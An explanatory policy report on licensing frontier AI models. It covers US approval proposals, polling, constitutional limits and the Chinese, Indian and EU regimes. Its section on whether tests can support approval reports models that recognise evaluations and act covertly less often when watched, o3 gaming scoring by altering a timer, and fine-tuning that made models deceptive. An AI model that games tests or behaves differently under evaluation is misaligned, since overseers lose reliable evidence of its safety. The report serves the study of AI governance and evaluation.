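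Altman's answer was to exempt less capable models. That works only while open-weight models stay below the licensing threshold. The purpose of licensing models above it may be to prevent publication of the weights, as it was for Matheny. Whether that is worth doing depends on how the harm people could do with published weights compares with the danger of a few organisations controlling the technology.

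A licensing agency could also come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call *capture*. Anderljung and colleagues thought this more likely if the agency lacked experts and had to rely on the companies for information. They suggested consulting independent experts, requiring officials to wait before working for a regulated company, and rotating them between jobs. The FAA's trouble with the 737 MAX shows how serious a shortage of experienced staff can be, and AI companies can usually pay staff far more than a government can.

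Americans for Prosperity was more worried about officials controlling the companies. It called licensing a backhanded attempt to license speech and asked whether GIPPR, a conservative chatbot, would get permission. The conflict-of-interest rules in the Senate framework would not prevent officials from abusing licensing to control speech. Narrow safety criteria and a right to appeal in court would help, although a company might still give in to an official to avoid a long delay.

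In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha, Cuéllar and other lawyers and computer scientists, mostly at Stanford, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They questioned whether regulators had the technical methods and expertise to make licensing work, and warned that it could reduce competition without achieving its purpose.

Supporters of licensing largely agreed that the necessary tests did not yet exist. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to invest in standards and expertise before imposing strict rules. But a regulator can sometimes issue licences before it can measure the risk well by requiring safeguards, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with containment buildings. An AI regulator could similarly require strong security and limited access whenever its tests were inconclusive, though this would restrict many safe models.

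### Public opinion

Anderljung and colleagues cite two polls on prior approval, with 52 and 70 per cent in favour. The first figure seems to be a mistake. They date the poll to January 2022, but the Monmouth University (2023) poll they cite took place in January 2023 and found 55 per cent in favour and 41 per cent against. Monmouth asked about a federal agency to regulate the use of AI "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices", so some respondents may have been thinking of prior approval and others only of regulation.

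Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran the second poll, asking 2,444 adults a very similar question online in April 2023. It estimated that 70 per cent were in favour and 21 per cent against. The polls used different sampling methods, so the 15-point difference may not be a real change in opinion. Rethink Priorities also cautioned that people might not have settled views on such an unfamiliar subject.

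The Program for Public Consultation's later survey, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked more directly about approval. It described a proposal under which an AI program that failed government-approved tests "would not be approved for general use". After reading arguments for and against, 79 per cent were in favour, including 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats. In the Monmouth poll, only 36 per cent of Republicans had supported an agency. Overall support had been stable since 2024, when the Program for Public Consultation found 81 per cent in favour. But the proposal covered programs that make decisions about such things as loans and hiring, and people may feel differently about frontier models.

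Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports a June 2026 survey in which 80 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk". That power is weaker than a licensing requirement, because the government would first have to find the risk. In the same survey, 89 per cent supported independent review before deployment.

Public support for federal oversight of AI varies considerably with the wording of the question. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about it in eight ways and found between 59 and 78 per cent support. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one. In a Gallup survey, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests, but only 54 per cent wanted the government to write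 the rules, about as many as wanted companies to write them together.

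## An approval process for frontier models worked out in detail, 2024 to 2025

The 2023 proposals gave few details of how a regulator would handle an application to train or release a frontier model. Two 2024 publications supplied many of the missing details. In January, Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, compared several ways to structure the licences. In August, Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* described a single scheme, from the developer's first meeting with the regulator to the withdrawal of permission.

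Smith describes two alternatives to separate licences for each stage, the arrangement in his Microsoft and OpenAI example. In the first, the developer gets a single licence before it starts and has to meet conditions throughout. In the second, the developer needs a licence only for deployment, but the licence depends on how it trained the model. The second is the lightest option, but the licensing may come too late to prevent theft.

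Smith considers three possible regulators. The Commerce Department has experience with export controls and AI testing, and the Energy Department has laboratories with experience in both supercomputers and nuclear secrets. Congress could also create a new agency. Smith thinks speed may be a regulator's most important quality, because AI changes so quickly.

*Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Energy Department, with most of its procedure based on the FAA's type certificate. The scheme covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, though the regulator can also bring in a smaller model with an unusual design. In August 2024 no known model had reached that threshold, but outside estimates put several later models above it. For each large project, the regulator sets up a Board of independent machine-learning experts, senior officials and any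 consultants it wants.

| Stage | Evidence, and who produces it | Who decides, and when | Ground for refusal or intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | Developer's design, schedule, capability forecasts, safety measures and security plan | Board, after inspecting; no fixed deadline | Forecasts not credible, or protection inadequate |
| **During training** | Developer's tests of unfinished versions; officials' inspections | Board, at any point in the run | Abilities far above the forecast |
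| **Before internal use** | Developer's tests for use by its own staff; regulator repeats a sample | Board; no fixed deadline | A requirement for that use not met |
| **Before release** | Developer's tests and arguments for every requirement; regulator repeats a sample | Board, on an agreed timetable but with no fixed deadline | A requirement not met, or doubts about the model as a whole |
| **After release** | Developer's incident reports; repeated tests; officials' inspections | Regulator, as long as the model is in use | Breach of the conditions |

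Internal use has no separate stage in *Certified Safe*, which treats it as a kind of deployment with its own requirements.

### Before training

Suppose a developer plans to train a model called Heron, which has 500 billion parameters and needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, 40,000 chips would finish the run in 87 days for about $167 million.

The developer first reports how much computing it intends to use. Because Heron is above the threshold, it then has to apply for a training authorisation. The application has five parts:

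- the model's design, training data and intended customers;
- a schedule with the number of operations in each phase;
- forecasts of what the model will be able to do at set points during training;
- safety measures, including regular tests for dangerous abilities;
- the security of every place where the developer will train or store the model.

The Board examines the forecasts most closely, because they determine how much protection the model needs. A developer can base them on scaling laws, which are regular patterns in how performance improves with more computing and data. Scaling laws can miss a sudden jump in one skill, so the protection has to be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast. Heron's developer predicts that the model will answer 35 to 45 per cent of the questions on a virology test halfway through training.

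The regulator could certify data centres in advance for different levels of security, according to the attackers they can withstand. A centre that keeps out ordinary criminals may not keep out a foreign intelligence service. Smith would also require controls on access to the model and hardware-based protection for its weights.

A developer could try to avoid the process by hiding the run. *Certified Safe* considers this a minor problem, partly because Executive Order 14110 required the owners of large computing clusters to report them. But the requirement applied only to clusters with a peak capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. If each of Heron's 40,000 chips has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the cluster reaches only 4 × 10^19 and would have been exempt. The order is also no longer in force. A licensing law would therefore need a much lower reporting threshold, or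 a duty on cloud companies to identify customers who rent thousands of chips.

### During training

Developers routinely save unfinished versions of a model, called checkpoints. Under the scheme, they would run cheap tests on checkpoints very often and the full set of tests less often. Officials would check that the training run matched the authorisation.

Halfway through training, Heron answers 58 per cent of the virology questions. The developer has to revise its later forecasts, even if it cannot explain the result. The Board can demand better security, or pause the run if it would have refused to authorise training given the new forecast. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that matches the best existing models after only a third of its training.

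Pausing Heron costs about $1.9 million a day if the developer has to keep renting the chips. This gives the developer a reason not to underestimate the model, while the cost of unnecessary security discourages it from overestimating. The two costs are unlikely to balance exactly. If extra security costs less than the expected cost of a pause, developers will forecast too high, which makes the run safer but the forecasts less useful.

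Meanwhile, the regulator writes Heron's certification basis, as the FAA does for a new aircraft, and the developer plans a test for each requirement. Aviation rules are very specific. Emergency lights, for example, must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. If Heron proves good at using the internet by itself, the regulator might add a condition that it obey robots.txt files, which list the pages on a website that automated visitors should avoid.

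*Certified Safe* advises regulators to start with broader principles, because nobody yet knows enough to write hundreds of exact rules for AI. That makes sense technically, but vague criteria would be a legal weakness in the United States.

### Before internal use

When training ends, the developer's engineers want to use Heron to write code for its successor. Internal use needs fewer rules about bias than public release, because only trusted employees see the answers, but theft and loss of control matter at least as much.

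The developer has to run Heron to test it, so the law has to distinguish testing from use. The law could limit access to a named group of testers and require a record of everything they do. Without such limits, a company could call months of ordinary engineering work a test.

*Certified Safe* describes secret internal use as one of the hardest violations to detect. The developer could copy the weights after a properly supervised run, and no customer would see the copy. An employee might report it, as one did at Volkswagen, which had fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Volkswagen misled regulators about the results until an employee told them the truth in August 2015. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers.

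### Before release

The developer now carries out the tests in its plan. It must try to draw out Heron's worst behaviour, using any method available to users in the planned deployment. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, for instance, the developer must test fine-tuned versions too. It submits results as they arrive so that officials can start checking early.

The regulator gets full access to the weights. It repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones, and adds private tests of its own. If Heron falls short, the Board can ask for more evidence, or the developer can change the model or the planned deployment. Changing the model means repeating a large share of the tests, so the developer will often prefer to narrow the deployment.

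Suppose Heron helps too much with dangerous biology to be released to the general public. The developer proposes to offer the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, with a filter on biological questions. The Board accepts and issues a *model deployment card*, which lists the permitted uses and the safeguards. Deploying Heron in any other way is unlawful.

*Certified Safe* predicts that reviews will get faster with practice, as they did at the FDA, where the median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 in 2022. But a developer that misses its own deadlines may have to wait longer for a decision, while the regulator faces no penalty for being late.

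### After release, and when a modified version must return

Heron's certificate has no expiry date. The developer reports incidents and near misses, and periodically repeats the capability tests with the regulator. Smith would also require monitoring of users' prompts and the model's responses. If inspectors find a breach, the regulator can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

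Later versions of Heron would need different treatment:

- **A safety patch.** Users find a way around Heron's refusals, and the developer fine-tunes the model to stop them. It notifies the regulator, and Heron usually stays in service while a sample of the tests is under way.
- **A specialist version.** The developer fine-tunes Heron on biology papers, using another 3 × 10^24 operations, for sale to drug companies. The threshold counts pretraining and fine-tuning together, so the total is 1.23 × 10^26. On a strict reading, the developer needs a new training authorisation, though possibly without a full Board, and then a new release approval.
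- **Published weights.** The developer has not changed the model, but the deployment card covers only a monitored service. Heron goes back to the release stage, where the tests must now include fine-tuning by hostile users.
- **New software around the same weights.** Software that lets Heron try a task many times and keep the best result can make it more capable. The developer doesn't have to apply again, so the repeated tests have to catch any new danger.

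A narrow change to a model can have wide effects. Mark and Scher describe research in which training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. A regulator that retested only the skill the developer meant to change would miss these effects.

The rules on modification also determine the regulator's workload. *Certified Safe* assumed that developers release a new generation every one to two years. In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If every release needed full approval, the Board would receive several applications a year from one company. If most counted as minor changes, public safety would depend largely on the smaller sample of tests.

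### Whether drug-style approval suits AI

Daniel Carpenter, whose studies of the FDA appear earlier, and Carson Ezell argued in 2024 that drug-style approval fits AI poorly in some respects. AI regulators lack the large samples and well-defined risks that drug regulators can rely on. Officials may also assume that future harms will resemble past ones, applicants may report false results, and there could be too many developers to supervise. But they also saw advantages. A company that will soon need approval for its next product has a reason to behave well now, and it will probably test more than it otherwise would.

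*Certified Safe* replies that a regulator can manage without exact probabilities. The FAA limits the expected number of casualties from a space launch to 0.0001, but an AI regulator could instead require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, provided that the risk is already below the level considered unacceptable. Public consultation and systematic lists of possible harms would help officials think beyond past accidents. To deter fraud, the regulator would repeat tests and protect whistleblowers.

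The reply about the number of developers is weaker. *Certified Safe* argues that frontier models are too expensive for many companies to build, but it also predicts that the cost of reaching the capabilities of a 10^26-operation model will fall from over $150 million in 2024 to about $1 million in 2028. This follows from two trends it cites. The computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a factor of 64 over four years, and the price of computing halves every two years, another factor of 4. Dividing $150 million by 256 gives about $600,000. Lighter rules for cheaper models would have the same drawback as a higher threshold, since the models would be no less capable.

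### Whether tests can support a yes-or-no decision

*Certified Safe* treats the difficulty of proving that a model meets its requirements as a serious unsolved problem. Later evidence supports that judgement.

Sample size remains a problem even with a large number of tests. By the same arithmetic as for drug trials, 100,000 test questions without a harmful answer show only that Heron's true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. At that rate, Heron could still give up to 3,000 harmful answers a day if users asked 100 million similar questions. The estimate also applies only if users ask the same sort of questions as the testers, whereas attackers search for questions that produce harmful answers.

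AI models can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to install a device to detect them. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would identify the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of test cases, but the model's output also mentioned more often that it was in a test. When the researchers reduced this awareness, covert actions increased, so the 0.4 per cent figure may understate how often the model acts covertly in ordinary use.

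In early 2026 Apollo gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model so often mentioned being in a test that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. A licensing law would need a rule for such cases. If the developer has the burden of proof, the regulator must refuse or delay approval, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the model.

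Tests can also measure the wrong thing. METR, another testing organisation, reported in June 2025 that o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case, it altered the timer instead of making a program faster. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that a program that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks in a customer-service test, because some requests were impossible and the correct response to them was to change nothing.

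Results also depend on how the test is set up. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that changing the software around GPT-5 could shift its score on a programming test by up to 11 percentage points. If the law required the regulator to refuse models that scored above 50 per cent on a virology test, Heron might be approved with one set-up and refused with another. The regulator would have to specify the set-up and update it whenever someone found a better one.

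These problems make approval harder to justify than refusal. If Heron produces a workable plan for a biological weapon, that shows it can, but if it doesn't, the testers may have used the wrong prompts or the model may have held back. Tests alone can justify approving a model that performs far below the danger level under every method the testers can think of. For a model near that level, the regulator needs other reasons to believe release is safe.

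### Safety cases

A safety case sets out those reasons in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Builders of submarines, railways and aircraft already write safety cases. *Certified Safe* suggests a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation, which divides the main claim into smaller claims until each is backed by evidence.

Heron's main claim might be that identity-checked customers will not get substantial help with biological weapons. The supporting claims would be that the model refuses most dangerous requests, that the filter stops most of the others, that the identity checks work and that thieves cannot take the weights. The Board could make each supporting claim a condition of the licence. If someone found a reliable way past the filter, the Board would know which part of the argument had failed and could suspend the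 licence until the developer fixed the problem.

Some researchers propose giving each claim a probability and combining them. Suppose the refusals, the filter and the identity checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, only 0.1 per cent get through. But if the same disguise defeats all three, 10 per cent get through, a hundred times as many. The Board should therefore spend much of its time examining whether the safeguards can fail together.

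A developer writing its own safety case may leave out the most awkward possibilities. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had not identified the danger, and an official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. An AI regulator would need staff whose job is to look for flaws in the developer's argument, and enough access to the model for them to test their objections.

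Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it reviewed safety cases before releasing models with certain dangerous capabilities, and that it would extend these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. Under a licence, someone outside the company would decide whether the safety case was good enough.

### Weights, code and free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government interference, so a court would have to decide whether releasing a model is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that the First Amendment protected source code, which programmers read. It did not extend this protection to object code, which only machines use. The court later withdrew its opinion, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

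Mark and Scher, who both work at organisations concerned with the dangers of AI, compare weights to object code, since people don't communicate by reading numbers like Heron's 500 billion weights. They think training algorithms are probably protected as speech, because engineers write and discuss them. The government could therefore restrict the release of Heron's weights more easily than a paper on how the developer trained Heron.

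They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model as those people's own speech, but this is uncertain too. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

#### Prior restraint

A government order that prevents speech before it happens is a *prior restraint*, and courts presume that it is unlawful. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing such an order only if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A ban on publishing AI research would have to meet that test, and they doubt that a speculative danger would be enough.

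Courts are more tolerant of licensing schemes. According to Mark and Scher, a scheme that restricts speech needs four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. *Certified Safe* has difficulty meeting three of these, because its early standards would be broad principles, its Board has no deadline for decisions, and the developer must prove that the model is safe.

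The burden of proof matters most, because if the government had to justify each refusal, it might lose whenever nobody could tell whether a model was dangerous. A court might not require the government to do this. In 1990, the main opinion in a Supreme Court case on licences for sex-related businesses did not require it of the city. The Court has also held that permit rules unrelated to the content of speech do not need the same special safeguards.

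A requirement to protect weights against theft has nothing to do with content, but a test of whether Heron explains how to make a pathogen probably does, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods of resolving disputes, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher expect judges to find the danger of biological weapons more convincing than the danger of losing control of AI.

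*Certified Safe* also proposes testing models for bias and misinformation. These requirements would be much harder to defend, because courts have not accepted misinformation as a general reason to restrict speech. Congress could lower the legal risk by limiting the grounds for refusing approval to a short list of severe dangers.

#### Delegation to an agency

No federal agency has the power to run such a scheme. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress before deciding questions of great economic or political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that the president could not safely rely on the Defense Production Act, which is mainly about securing supplies for national defence. Congress would have to give an agency explicit power to restrict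 training and release.

The agency would then have to write its rules. White House review of an important draft can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final version can take 90 more. These stages can take up to 240 days in total, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. A standard form for collecting information from ten or more companies needs separate approval. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, but the stages they list add up to 268, so their total seems to omit the final 60-day review.

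Agencies can skip public comment on a rule for good cause, and a court accepted that justification for a 2003 rule that let the government revoke pilots' certificates on security grounds. Courts interpret the exception narrowly, though, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the AI regulator from the comment requirement. The regulator could also put the details of its tests in non-binding guidance, as the FAA does, so that it could revise them more quickly. But it would then have trouble refusing a licence solely because a model had failed one of those tests.

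The last question is what a developer is entitled to after the early stages. Heron's developer has spent about $167 million on a run that the Board authorised, and might claim that the government cannot now deny it a return on that money without a fair procedure. Mark and Scher want the law to specify what right a developer acquires, and when. Congress could follow the example of the Fermi 1 reactor, whose construction permit did not guarantee permission to operate. The training authorisation would then not guarantee permission to release the model, and the developer would bear the risk of a refusal.

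## Permission systems for AI in China, India and the European Union, 2023 to 2026

Since August 2023, companies in China have waited for an official decision before opening chatbots to the public. In March 2024, India briefly asked companies to get government permission. The European Union lets developers release a model first but can stop them later. The clearest licence in the strict sense is the export licence that China proposed in October 2026.

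### Filing a public AI service in China

Seven Chinese government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023, which took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to companies that offer the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. If the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice includes almost any public chatbot, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Rules from 2022 already imposed both duties on influential services that recommend content to users, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). A company that only trains a model, uses it internally or sells it abroad does not have to file.

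The company first tests the service itself or hires a firm to do it. China's cybersecurity standards committee published the pass marks in February 2024, and a national standard with much the same tests took effect in November 2025. The main ones are:

- The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion and discrimination to breaches of privacy. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.
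- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another 300 that it ought to answer. This stops a company from passing by making the model refuse every question about politics.
- Staff read at least 4,000 samples of the training data, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.

The company sends the results to the provincial branch of the CAC, which questions the model itself and passes the file to Beijing.

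These tests measure how a model usually behaves. A model that gave unacceptable answers 8 per cent of the time would pass the first test about 99 times in 100. That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but it would be far too high for instructions on making a pathogen. The 2024 document mentioned biological weapons and self-replication as risks to watch but set no pass mark for either.

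#### Is the filing a licence?

Formally, China's filing requirement is not a licence. The 2022 rules require a company to file within ten working days after its service starts. Chinese law also prevents ministries from creating new licences on their own authority, which may be why the measures use the term "filing". Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) classes the requirement as business registration.

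In practice, companies wait for approval before a public launch, as Baidu did before opening its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that, according to an employee, one AI company failed the first time for unclear reasons, asked its competitors what to change, and passed on the second attempt after months. Because companies can fail, the system is de facto licensing of public launches rather than just a registry, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* calls it a licensing regime.

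Companies that build an app on someone else's filed model have an easier route, because they only have to register with the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator's latest two-monthly notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by 31 October 2026. Apps already in use must display the name and filing number of the model behind them, so that customers can check it.

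The number of filed services is growing quickly and reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC added 48 in January and February 2026 and 133 in September and October. Faster processing may be part of the reason. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), citing a city press conference, reports that Beijing's internet office began advising applicants individually and cut the average filing time from four months to two. A model that earns money for 18 months would then lose about 11 per cent of that period to filing, down from about 22 per cent.

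The CAC publishes the services that succeed but not the applications that fail, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. Enforcement figures do not provide one either. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the first stage of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, but it does not give the number that lacked a filing.

### Announcement 48 and the Chinese export catalogue

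Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The government added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless it sold its American business. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposed 40 additions in AI, biomedicine and solar power. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of these technologies and require a licence for the other 26. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm JT&N, counts 6 prohibitions and 17 licence requirements among the 23 AI entries.

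Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the entries in English. The prohibitions include software that uses AI to write and disguise malicious code for attacks on critical systems, AI agents for sensitive settings such as defence, and models trained on what China classes as "core data". Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, would need a licence. JT&N notes an exception, subject to further conditions, for models in which such data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that limit is 15 billion tokens.

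A licence would also be necessary to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- the model ranks in the world's top ten for certain qualities.

According to ChinaTalk (2026), no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, for training compute, by 20 October, and the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four models exceeded the second threshold, for model size. The difference comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. For example, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters might use 60 billion at a time and train on 3 × 10^13 tokens. The formula C = 6ND counts only the parameters in use, so training needs 6 × (6 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.08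 × 10^25 operations. That is about a tenth of the first threshold, but the model would still need an export licence because of its size.

The third test is vague. The draft does not say who would do the ranking. ChinaTalk lists safety among the qualities that count, so a developer might need a licence because its model was unusually safe.

#### What counts as an export

In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson explained that the need for a licence depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a model through a website or an app does not receive the technology, so the developer needs no licence. Installing the model on computers abroad is an export. If the developer controls those computers, it may qualify for an automatic licence, which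 it would get more or less on application.

Automatic licences would also be available for open-source releases, and weights that are already public fall outside the controls. A company selling a private copy of its weights to one foreign customer could therefore face a full review, while a company releasing its weights publicly would not. The ministries may want to keep valuable technology from particular foreign buyers without harming China's open-source developers, since the rules make little sense as a precaution against misuse. ChinaTalk puts the entry for frontier models among the controls that mainly protect intellectual property.

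The export permission would be a licence in the strict sense unless the export qualified for an automatic one. Under the existing regulations, a company that wants to export a restricted technology must get a letter of intent from the authorities before it negotiates seriously with the buyer. The authorities normally decide within 30 working days. The company then applies for the licence with the signed contract, and officials have another 15 working days to decide. But the licence would provide little evidence of whether the model was safe for people in the receiving country.

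#### Registration before the rules are final

One part of Announcement 48, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Until the new catalogue is in force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement also covers exports already under way. It applies when a company sells the technology abroad, lets a foreigner use it under a private licence, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. JT&N says this registration is not an export licence.

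ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a duty in earlier revisions and thinks the ministry wants better information before deciding what to license. It links the rule on ownership to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. With the new catalogue, officials could use export law in a similar case.

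The ministries stopped taking comments on 15 November. A commentary in state media, Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, then defended the catalogue as routine and said most AI technologies would remain free to export. Two law firms' notes from early December still treat the catalogue as a draft (Yulchon, *China Moves To Expand Export Controls*, 2026; Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, 2026). On 30 November the commerce ministry announced that exports of certain legged robots would need licences from 29 December, but it did so under a different law, on goods with both civilian and military uses (HK01, *商務部對腿式機械人實施出口管制 涉軍民兩用涵蓋7項關鍵指標*, 2026).

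### India's permission requirement of March 2024

In February 2024 a user in India asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist and posted the answer, which offended the government. On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent platforms an advisory. It required anyone offering Indian users an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model to get the government's explicit permission and label the model as unreliable. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done to comply.

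The advisory imposed a licence requirement in form, but it did not define an under-tested model, name a test, or set a deadline for officials to decide. Almost every language model is unreliable to some degree, so the wording could have covered all of them. The legal basis was also doubtful, because the ministry relied on rules about the care online platforms must take over their users' content, and Parliament had never given it the power to approve AI models.

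Start-ups and investors protested. On 4 March a junior minister said that the advisory was meant for large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, although the text contained no such exemption. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and kept the labelling requirement. No grant or refusal of permission became public in those two weeks.

India has since preferred to rely on existing law. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommended voluntary measures and stated that a separate AI statute was not yet needed, and rules of February 2026 require labels on realistic AI-generated media. The government can still stop a service after release. It banned TikTok in 2020 under its power to block online content for reasons of security or public order, and could use the same power to block a chatbot.

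### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for systems with a particular use and for the general-purpose models that many of them run on. A system is high-risk if, for example, it ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or serves as a safety component in a machine. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, as makers of toys and machinery do.

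In most of the areas the Act lists, including hiring and credit, the provider assesses its own system. A *notified body* must examine some biometric systems and many products that already needed outside assessment. Notified bodies are independent assessors designated by a member state or, under an agreement, by a country outside the EU. If the body refuses a certificate, the provider may not sell the system, which has much the same effect on the provider as being refused a licence. However, the body is usually private and certifies only that the system meets the legal requirements.

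In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so nobody knows yet how long assessments will take. In medical devices, where notified bodies do similar work, manufacturers have often waited more than a year.

The EU AI Act does require providers to get a national authority's approval for a narrower activity, testing certain high-risk systems on people in real conditions before selling them. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may generally go ahead, as drug companies could after 60 days under the 1938 American law.

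### General-purpose models in the European Union

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk". The provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Heron's 87-day training run would use 1.2 × 10^26 operations and pass the threshold on the eighth day. But the developer would know this when it planned the run, so it would have to notify the Commission earlier.

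The provider must also test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and most of the leading American developers have signed at least its safety chapter. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards around the time of release, but do not have to wait for a reply.

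Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

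The Act allows a provider that has met its duties to release a model without first getting official consent. The Commission's powers concern whether the provider has met those duties and whether the model turns out to be dangerous. Under a licensing system, the developer loses money while officials decide, whereas the EU's rules let the model stay on sale during an investigation, so the public carries the risk. This is reasonable for a model on the provider's own servers, but it works much less well for published weights, which nobody can recall.

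European regulators had stopped AI services in this way before the Act existed. On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The Commission's powers are too new to have a comparable record of use.

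### What the authorities learn and what they can refuse

| | What the authority learns before release | What it can refuse beforehand | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China: public AI service** | Test results, data sources and safeguards; officials also question the model | The filing, and so in practice the launch | Order corrections or suspend the service |
| **China: export of listed technology** | Recipient, purpose and expected value, through registration | Nothing yet under the new entries; a licence once they take effect | Punish unlawful exports |
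| **India** | Nothing specific to AI models | Nothing since 15 March 2024 | Block a service on grounds such as security |
| **EU: high-risk system, from 2027 or 2028** | A register entry for most listed uses; a notified body sees the full file for some systems | A certificate, where a notified body is involved | Restrict or withdraw the system; fine the provider |
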